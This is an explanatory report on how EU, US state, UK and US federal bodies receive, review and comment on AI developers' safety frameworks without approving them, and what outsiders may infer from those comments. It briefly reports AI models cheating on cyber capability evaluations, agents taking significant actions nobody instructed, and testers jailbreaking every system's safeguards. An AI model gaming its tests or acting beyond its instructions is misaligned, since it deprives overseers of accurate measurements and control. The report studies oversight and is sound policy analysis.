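# Regulators' public statements about AI developers' safety frameworks, and what third parties may infer from them

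## What is an AI safety framework, and which public bodies see it?

An AI safety framework is a developer's own written policy for assessing and reducing the severe risks of its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Public bodies in Europe, the United States and Britain now receive and read these documents, test the models they cover and sometimes comment in public, but almost none of these bodies approves a framework. Customers, investors, insurers and courts still see the comments, and what they may conclude from one depends first on what the framework contains and what information the commenting body had.

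METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of an AI safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but some places now require them by law. The term is "frontier AI framework" in American state laws and "Safety and Security Framework" in the European Union's code.

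### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has the usual parts of a safety framework. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it describes a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, called a threat model, and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

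OpenAI's thresholds are fairly concrete. In the wording METR reproduces, a model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could do with 2021 tools. The model is Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without human intervention.

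OpenAI then tests its models for signs that they have reached a threshold. These evaluations must draw out everything a model can do, which specialists call elicitation, because a model that scores badly with clumsy prompts may do much better with a skilled user.

The framework combines safeguards and the conditions for halting in one rule. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models and recommends which safeguards a model needs. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimized". An outsider could fairly easily establish whether the tests took place and whether the group met, but would find it much harder to check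 whether the group judged well.

OpenAI first used the upper threshold on 1 September 2026, when it rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Any official comment on "OpenAI's framework" therefore needs a date, and preferably a version number.

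Other companies' documents differ more than the shared label suggests. All twelve that METR compared in December 2025 described safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers someone would have to take to steal a model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to full elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do during testing. Knowing only that a developer "has a safety framework" therefore tells a reader little, since the document may lack the part the reader has in mind.

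### Four things a comment may concern

A public comment on a developer's safety work can be about the text of the framework, the developer's adherence to it, one particular model, or the company's governance. In the case of OpenAI's Astra, a comment on the text could address whether OpenAI set the Critical threshold sensibly. A comment on adherence could address whether OpenAI put the promised safeguards in place once Astra crossed that threshold. A comment on the model could address how likely Astra is to do harm with those safeguards on, and a comment on governance could address whether the Safety Advisory Group can overrule executives who want an early release.

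A favourable answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A company can follow a weak framework exactly, or ignore an excellent one under commercial pressure. A model can be harmless today only because it is not very capable, however its developer's committees are set up.

The laws differ in the same way. Signatories of the EU code must assess their own frameworks at least once a year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, distinguishes two parts of this assessment: adequacy (whether the procedures deal effectively with the risks) and adherence (whether the company followed them). Illinois will require outside auditors to examine adherence. The White House accord of September 2026 is almost entirely about governance.

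### Review, approval and their neighbours

Everyday speech runs several official acts together, and the differences matter a good deal here.

Review is reading or testing something against a standard, whether or not a decision follows. A teacher who comments on a pupil's draft has reviewed it. Approval is a formal decision that something meets a legal standard, and its maker may not proceed without it. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes. Sanger adds that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help to produce.

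Non-objection is weaker than approval. A neighbour who tells the planning office she will not oppose an extension has not commented on its foundations. Endorsement is a public recommendation or expression of confidence, and it need not rest on any examination. Assurance is a reviewer's stated degree of confidence in a claim. An accountant who checks a charity's books may give "reasonable" assurance that the accounts are right in all important respects, or only "limited" assurance, which means that the accountant found nothing to suggest they are wrong.

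It also matters whether a statement comes from a regulator or a government evaluator. A regulator has legal power to enforce rules against a developer, while an evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models but has no such power. Newspapers and customers easily confuse the two.

### The European Union

The EU has the most elaborate of these regimes. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office, the European Commission's department for such models, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it, as METR notes in its comparison of the European and American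 rules, updated in July 2026.

The duty to write a framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drawn up under Article 56, rather than from Article 55 itself. Companies may sign the Code to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter; Meta declined. A company outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the Commission's guidelines, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), such a company should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information because the AI Office will understand its methods less well.

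A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute, it must give the AI Office complete, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. Before launch, the signatory must also file a model report that justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable. The public is entitled only to summaries of the framework and the report, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

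No EU body has to approve either document before the launch. The Commission has been able to use its powers to intervene since 2 August 2026, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the developer's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101, in the text adopted in 2024, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

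The Act also provides for one kind of published verdict. Under Article 56, the AI Office and a board of member states assess whether a code of practice is an adequate route to compliance, and publish the result. This adequacy opinion contains no finding about any company that signed the code, though readers could easily mistake it for one. Article 78's confidentiality rules cover what the Commission learns from a company's own documents.

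### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, instead requires frameworks to be public. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website, in the statutory text that Kodama and Chen reproduce. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

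Developers send some material to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The office is an emergency agency and does not issue licenses. From 2027, it must publish a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents.

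The law makes a company's own promises binding. A developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, or breaks its own, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. A separate prohibition covers false statements about risk. The penalty is small for the largest developers, and a court finding that a company had broken its own safety policy would probably harm it more in other ways.

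New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to METR, the two main differences are that New York requires a more detailed framework and that developers must report critical incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. When Governor Hochul's office announced the agreed bill in December 2025, it said that penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a new office in the department would publish annual reports.

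Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside check, which the other two states lack. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. Every large developer must then hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework rules, explains where and why it departed from them in any important way, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version of the report public, and to send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which may ask for access to the full report.

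METR reads this as a procedural audit because the statute nowhere tells the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. That seems right, so a clean report could show only that the company wrote a framework, published it and did what it had promised. Illinois also requires a large developer to keep a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement is a filing with a fee, and officials make no finding on safety when they accept it, although the requirement looks a little like a licence.

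### The evaluators in London and Washington

AISI, part of the British government's technology department, tests models before and after release with the developers' agreement, which no statute requires them to give. It can publish findings about a model's abilities or the strength of its safeguards, but it cannot order a change or block a release. Developers do not have to submit a framework for AISI to judge as part of this testing.

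Its American counterpart works on the same basis and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that writes technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October, it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. The agencies also invited developers to voluntarily share details of such incidents and of near-misses.

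The federal government also has a "framework", which is different from a developer's. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme in which companies share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If a company had claimed at that point to have followed the framework, customers could not have checked the claim.

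### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and a longer legal commentary on Mondaq both stress that it is voluntary. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

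1. internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

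Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty and no federal agency supervises compliance. Mondaq notes that its terms don't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. Sanger thinks the accord goes further than the pledges President Biden obtained in 2023 in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could warn of dangers. How much that adds depends on terms the signatories left open.

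On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

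The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. This is plausible for a definite promise, such as hiring an auditor by a stated day. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise only to aim for something.

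The table sets the regimes side by side, as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Developer must publish | Developer sends in confidence, and to whom | Approval before release? | What the public body may publish | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of framework and model report, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Unredacted framework, model report and serious incidents, to the AI Office | No | Its view of the Code's adequacy; company papers stay confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
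| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report for each new frontier model | Summaries of internal-use risk and critical incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | No | Yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | No | Annual reports, according to the governor's office | $1 million, then $3 million, according to the governor's office |
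| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Critical incidents within 72 hours, to the emergency agency and Attorney General; full audit report on request | No, but a disclosure statement must be on file | The duty to publish audit results falls on the developer | $1,000 a day without a statement; otherwise similar to California, according to METR |
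| UK AISI | Nothing | Model access, by agreement | No | Findings from its tests | None |
| US CAISI, now CAISSI | Nothing | Model access and incident details, by agreement | No | Findings from its tests; voluntary guidance | None |
| White House accord | Nothing; audit reports may stay private | Nothing to government; audit reports go to a board committee | No | Not specified | None in the accord |

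Officials in two places may comment on "the framework" of the same company after reading different documents. The AI Office can read the unredacted text, while a Californian reads the version on the company's website, which the developer may lawfully have redacted. AISI's testers may know a model well without having any special access to the policy behind it. New York officials will not receive anything under the RAISE Act's framework and reporting duties before January 2027, so any comment they make before then must rest on the public text or on information obtained under some other power.

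## Why do these bodies review frameworks without approving them?

Legislators chose to leave approval out of these laws, and officials and commentators give several reasons for keeping it out. Some reasons are better than others, and some apply to a regulator such as the AI Office but not to an evaluator such as AISI.

### Letting the firm write the plan

The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described the general approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under this approach, the state requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. This differs from telling a factory which filter to install or limiting the soot that leaves its chimney. Meat processors, for instance, must identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits there and keep records for an inspector.

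Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which firms differ too much for one technical rule and officials cannot easily measure the result they care about. Frontier AI fits both conditions, because developers build and sell their models in different ways and nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes that have not happened. A developer also knows its own systems better than any inspector does. The weakness is that a firm can write a plan that satisfies the inspector without changing much about how it operates.

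A regulator can let companies write their own safety documents and still require approval. Operators of oil platforms in British waters write their own safety cases (structured arguments that an installation is safe), and the regulator must accept the case before the platform can operate. So there must be a further reason why AI regulators review developers' frameworks without approving them.

### Responsibility and later enforcement

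One reason is that responsibility should stay with the developer, which can change or stop a model fastest. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* likewise presents AISI's findings as helping companies make their own deployment decisions. Officials may also worry about legal claims from people who relied on their approval.

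But approval doesn't have to shift responsibility away from the developer. A drug company that hides trial data is still responsible after a regulator has approved the drug. The risk of shifting responsibility is a better reason to word approvals carefully than to avoid giving them.

The Commission has a better reason not to approve frameworks, because it may later have to fine a company whose framework it has read. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies in late August 2026, and that signing the Code exempts nobody from the law. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents and how they had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If the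 Commission had approved their frameworks beforehand, both companies could have replied that they were following a plan it had found good enough.

Even if a statute made approval conditional and revocable, as it is for aircraft, withdrawing it would be slow and embarrassing. A regulator that has never approved a framework therefore keeps some extra freedom to take enforcement action. This cannot explain why AISI reviews frameworks without approving them, because AISI has no enforcement powers.

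### "Too nascent" for a certificate

In its October 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its own reason, calling the science "too nascent" for independent tests to act as certification, which it defined as confident assurance that a particular system is "safe".

AISI did not know how much of a model's full ability its tests drew out, and thought it was far from being able to claim that they came close to what a determined user might achieve. It had only begun to define capability thresholds, and wanted eventually to specify in advance which test results would count as crossing each one. Its testers also needed versions of the model without safeguards, and enough time before launch. A weak test can miss dangerous abilities, so a certificate based on one would be more likely to clear a dangerous model than to reject a safe one.

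The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't seem to have revised this view. As of 26 October 2026, it had announced no certification scheme on its blog, and no title or summary there suggested a change. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, from August 2026, still describes AISI as a body that neither approves nor bans models.

The science has still advanced. In July 2026, a network of ten members, including the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable scoring, elicitation and record-keeping, the kind of issues a certifier would need settled. In October, AISI set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently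 need and how to develop them.

Better models have made testing harder. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use changed the agent's measured capability, so a pass could depend on how much the tester allowed. In December 2025, AISI said it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But its testers needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safeguards. No developer could have earned a certificate that its safeguards were unbreakable, but a developer might have earned one stating how long its safeguards had resisted a given team.

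AISI's argument is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against approving a framework as a document. Four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had no conditions for halting development. An official needs no mature science to see such a gap, and could send a framework back for that reason alone. But the science cannot yet show that a framework with all the necessary parts will keep the risk low, and customers would very likely take her approval to mean that it will.

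Some of the difficulty may also remain after the science matures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as success at the task, assuming Astra could have done it. That choice risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. It is defensible, but no experiment can show whether overstating an ability is worse than missing one. If Lena is right, better tests alone will not produce an agreed meaning of "safe", and somebody will still have to choose one.

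### Staff, access and time

AISI said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, and its access depends on voluntary agreements. These looked fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold other new models until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test Astra before its release, and by October it was also testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister cautioned, however, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If AISI had been issuing approvals, Mythos 5.1 would have lacked one, and customers could have mistaken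 AISI's lack of access for a bad result.

The AI Office has a legal right to see frameworks and can draw on a panel of 60 scientific experts, but the Code's deadlines can leave it about a week to read a framework before launch. By comparison, AISI's most thorough tests of a model take several weeks. A real approval procedure would have to delay launches or require companies to submit their documents much earlier.

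Governments can fix some of this with money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of AI, put the typical cost of an effective safety regulator at more than £100 million a year in *Safety first?* (2024). It said an AI regulator might cost more, and suggested fees or levies on industry. Experts are harder to hire. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

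### Frozen texts, blame and capture

Frameworks change often. METR's December 2025 comparison accounted for several updated policies, and OpenAI began rewriting its own framework after the Hugging Face breach. If every revision needed approval, a company might keep an outdated safeguard because an official had once accepted it. But requiring approval would also stop a company from quietly lowering a threshold when a rival pulled ahead. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by letting companies tighten their frameworks at once and requiring permission only to loosen them, though some changes, such as replacing one test with another, are hard to classify as either.

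Approval also exposes officials to blame. If they approve a model that later causes a disaster, they will face an inquiry, but nobody will thank them for an uneventful launch. They may therefore refuse too often, or qualify every approval until it means very little. This probably explains much of their caution. It is a reason to improve the institutions, but it does little to show that the public is better off if officials make no decision.

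Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious worry. Officials depend on developers for models, information and often recruits, and developers want to help set the standards. In September 2026, MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported such a campaign. But capture can also affect a body that only comments. An official who is too friendly with a company can give it mild comments in private, leaving no formal decision for a court or competitor to challenge.

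### The case for approval

When public bodies decline to approve frameworks, developers decide whether their own frameworks are good enough. Developers have the clearest interest in deciding that they are, because they lose money by waiting. Customers and the public cannot judge the frameworks themselves, since they lack the unredacted text, the test results and usually the expertise.

By May 2024, three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give AISI the early access it had asked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that month that testing is meaningful only if a statute gives someone the power to keep a product off the market. Without that power, it said, AI testing resembles drug trials run to the drug company's own standards, with no regulator able to reject the drug. The access problem has changed since then, but still no statute gives anyone that power. In 2025 the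 institute asked who should decide what "safe AI" means and how the government could know that a system was safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

The institute also responded to the argument that the science is too immature, saying that in other industries the power to refuse approval gives regulators the leverage to set standards. A developer has more reason to pay for better evidence if it cannot sell until it has convinced a regulator. On this view, the science AISI called "too nascent" is immature partly because approval isn't required, and a regulator that waits for it to mature first could wait indefinitely. This seems to me the best argument for approval, although it leaves open what a regulator should do in the first years, when it must decide with the tests it has.

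Hatheway made a similar point in May 2026 about a reported White House plan under which officials would examine models before release but might not be able to block them. She wrote that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight.

Most proposals from later in 2026 stop short of approval. In November three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent the European Council an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. In Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up the Commission's requests for information with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. A regulator could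 do this without approving a framework. Verification would show whether a company had told the truth about its tests, which readers of today's frameworks mostly have to take on trust.

In September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Mandatory testing does not necessarily mean mandatory approval, since a company could be required to test a model but remain free to release it whatever the result. In October, some 400 scientists proposed a body to set industry-wide containment standards, with independent oversight of dangerous models, as Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt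 az AI-ra* (2026) reported. The AI researcher Yann LeCun declined to sign because he thought the recent incidents mainly reflected engineering mistakes.

### The case against licensing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the White House accord's arrangement, in which a developer chooses its own auditor and the auditor needs no government licence. It argues that this avoids the usual problems of licensing and lets methods change with the technology. The auditor still examines the developer's claims before any harm occurs, and its report could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

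A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Cato also concedes that the accord leaves open which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit means the government will not sue. An approval regime would have to answer these questions, and they remain even without a licence. Cato's stronger point is that, without clear limits on its role, the government could punish a developer with little justification. A licence would give it another way to do so.

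Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, share that concern. They want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They would focus instead on transparency, government expertise and verification technology, which would be useful even if the feared risks never arrived. A later approval regime would need the same things, so part of the disagreement over approval is about what to do first.

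### What would count as evidence that approval had become feasible?

AISI's 2024 list is the closest any official body has come to setting conditions for certification. According to the list, a certifier would need thresholds tied to specific routes to harm, advance agreement on which results cross them, good evidence that tests come close to measuring a model's full capabilities, and reliable access with enough time. Outsiders could see progress on most of these. The scientific objection would be much weaker if separate teams tested the same model and reached the same verdict, and users did not soon afterwards find abilities that all the teams had missed.

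Supporters of approval differ over how much proof to demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute would create the powers first and expect the methods to follow, so it would look for a statute, a budget and guaranteed access. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* draws a more demanding comparison with the European standard for large aircraft, which requires any failure that could destroy the aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

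Opponents of licensing would want evidence about the regulator as well as about the tests. Judging by its questions, Cato would look for written criteria, a named decision-maker, limits on sanctions and a clear rule about what a favourable finding protects. A regulator could start providing such evidence at little expense by having two groups of officials grade the same frameworks separately and publishing how often they agreed. If the groups often disagreed, the regulator would have a good reason to keep withholding approval. Close agreement would show that officials could apply a standard consistently, though the standard itself might still be wrong.

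## What do public bodies say about a developer's framework?

Public bodies have said a good deal about frontier AI companies but very little about the quality of any one company's framework. They list the companies that have signed a code, judge the code, and publish test scores for models. An authority's options, ordered from least to most commitment, are silence, listing, hosting a company's policy, an adequacy opinion on a code, published test results, limited assurance, non-objection and approval. This order is a poor guide to how much a reader learns. A customer may learn more from a page of test scores, which doesn't commit AISI to any view of a company, than from a regulator's promise not to object.

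### A scale from accounting

Accountants have long had to tell readers how thoroughly they checked something before signing it. Under ISAE 3000, their international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts, one party makes a claim, and an independent practitioner compares it with stated criteria and gives the intended readers a written conclusion. The criteria must be precise enough for competent practitioners to apply them consistently. The claim "we ran our biological weapons tests on every model before release" meets this requirement, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

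A practitioner who gives reasonable assurance has gathered enough evidence to make the chance of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively. One who gives limited assurance has done less work, often questioning staff and comparing documents, and accepts a higher chance of being wrong. That practitioner usually states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" that points to a serious mistake.

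Suppose a developer claims that it installed every promised safeguard before each of its 20 releases. An auditor giving reasonable assurance might inspect the records and settings behind most of those releases, while one giving limited assurance might interview the safety team and read its checklists. If the team had skipped a safeguard but ticked the box anyway, an auditor would probably notice only by checking the settings.

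Accountants also offer a service called "agreed-upon procedures", in which they carry out a fixed list of checks and report the results without drawing an overall conclusion. Published model tests resemble this service most closely.

No public body seems to have issued an ISAE 3000 report on a developer's safety framework, so the last column of the table is an analogy.

| Statement | What officials examined | Standard | What they assert | What they disclaim or leave open | When it goes stale | Closest level of assurance |
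|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing | Everything | Does not apply | None |
| Listing | A form or a set of filed papers | Whether the paperwork is in order | The company signed or filed | The quality of its safety work | When the company withdraws or changes its practice | None |
| Hosting a policy | Possibly only whether the company answered | None applied to each company | This is the company's text | Whether the policy is good, or followed | At the policy's next version | None |
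| Adequacy opinion | The text of a code | The legal duties the code should cover | The code covers them | The conduct of every signatory | When the code, the law or the risks change | None for any company |
| Test results | One version of a model, on chosen tasks | Benchmarks and other models, usually with no pass mark | The scores | Untested abilities and real conditions | At the next version, or when users find better methods | None; findings only |
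| Limited assurance | A stated claim, with modest checks | Criteria stated in the report | Nothing found against the claim | Faults that a fuller search would find | After the period the report covers | Limited |
| Non-objection | Varies | The authority's own legal question | It will not oppose a step | Whether the step is good or safe | When the facts or conditions change | Usually none |
| Approval | The evidence a law requires | A legal standard | The product or document meets it | Uses outside the approved conditions | On expiry, withdrawal or an important change | Often comparable to reasonable |

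### Silence

A measure in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to give the AI Office access to their frameworks, but it does not require the Office to reply. A developer that hears nothing cannot tell whether officials liked its framework or have opened it yet, and an outsider knows even less.

A public body may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the developer. In 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported shortcomings related to censorship and security. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, contains no censorship results. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary about the change in a letter that August. He cited press reports that CAISI had "ceased publishing information on content manipulation"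 and could not publish some of its model assessments.

The letter contains allegations and questions, and doesn't establish why CAISI left the subject out. Still, the missing results gave readers no basis to infer that GLM-5.2 had passed a censorship test, since CAISI may not have run one or may have withheld the result.

### Signatures, filings and hosted policies

A company signs the EU Code by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, according to the European Commission (2025). There is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The procedure does not include an examination of the company's framework.

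A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Fastweb and Almawave. A company can be on the list without needing a safety framework, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Other companies may choose to apply the chapter to less risky models, in which case the Commission expects them to specify which ones.

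A company's absence from the list is just as hard to interpret. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, and warns that new names may take time to appear. Meta is absent because it refused to sign. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act. That was Meta's opinion of the Code, and officials had made no finding about Meta.

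China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion, along with a self-assessment, and publishes lists of the filings. These filings cover particular algorithms rather than safety frameworks. In notices accompanying the lists, the regulator warns that a filing is not recognition of the company, product or service, and that nobody may use the filing for commercial purposes.

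Chinese rules also require the company to display its filing number prominently on its website or app. Users see an official number on a product that the regulator has expressly declined to recommend, and some will probably mistake it for official approval. The European list has no comparable warning beside it. The Code contains one, but few visitors to the list are likely to open the Code.

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British technology secretary asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including model evaluation and security. The government gathered the answers on the summit's website and separately published a guide to emerging safety practices. It did not publish grades for the companies.

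This let outsiders compare the policies with one another and with the guide. But the government had confirmed only that the companies had answered. A policy on an official website gains some of the government's authority even if no official has vouched for its contents. The collection also became outdated quickly. OpenAI's answer predates even the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published that December.

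### The Commission's opinion on the Code

The Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 is a more substantial statement, because officials assessed whether the Code covers "the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". That test comes from Article 56(6) of the AI Act, as reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Article 55 sets duties on systemic risk, while Article 53 sets duties for all general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" these obligations, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

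Officials reached this conclusion by comparing the Code with the Act, in effect asking whether the Code's steps were a suitable way to meet the Act's duties. They didn't need to read any company's framework for that, and they couldn't have drawn on a record of compliance because the duties only began to apply the next day.

CADE reports that the Commission acknowledged the Code had no formal performance indicators but found its reporting commitments adequate for the time being. Without such indicators, two officials could read the same model report and reasonably disagree about whether the company had kept its commitments.

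The Code also leaves the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to the companies. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe it, each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, divides the risks into tiers, and then determines whether its model meets the criteria. Two companies could both follow this procedure and accept quite different levels of risk. In that opinion, the Commission found the Code's requirement to set criteria adequate, but did not find that any company's criteria were adequate.

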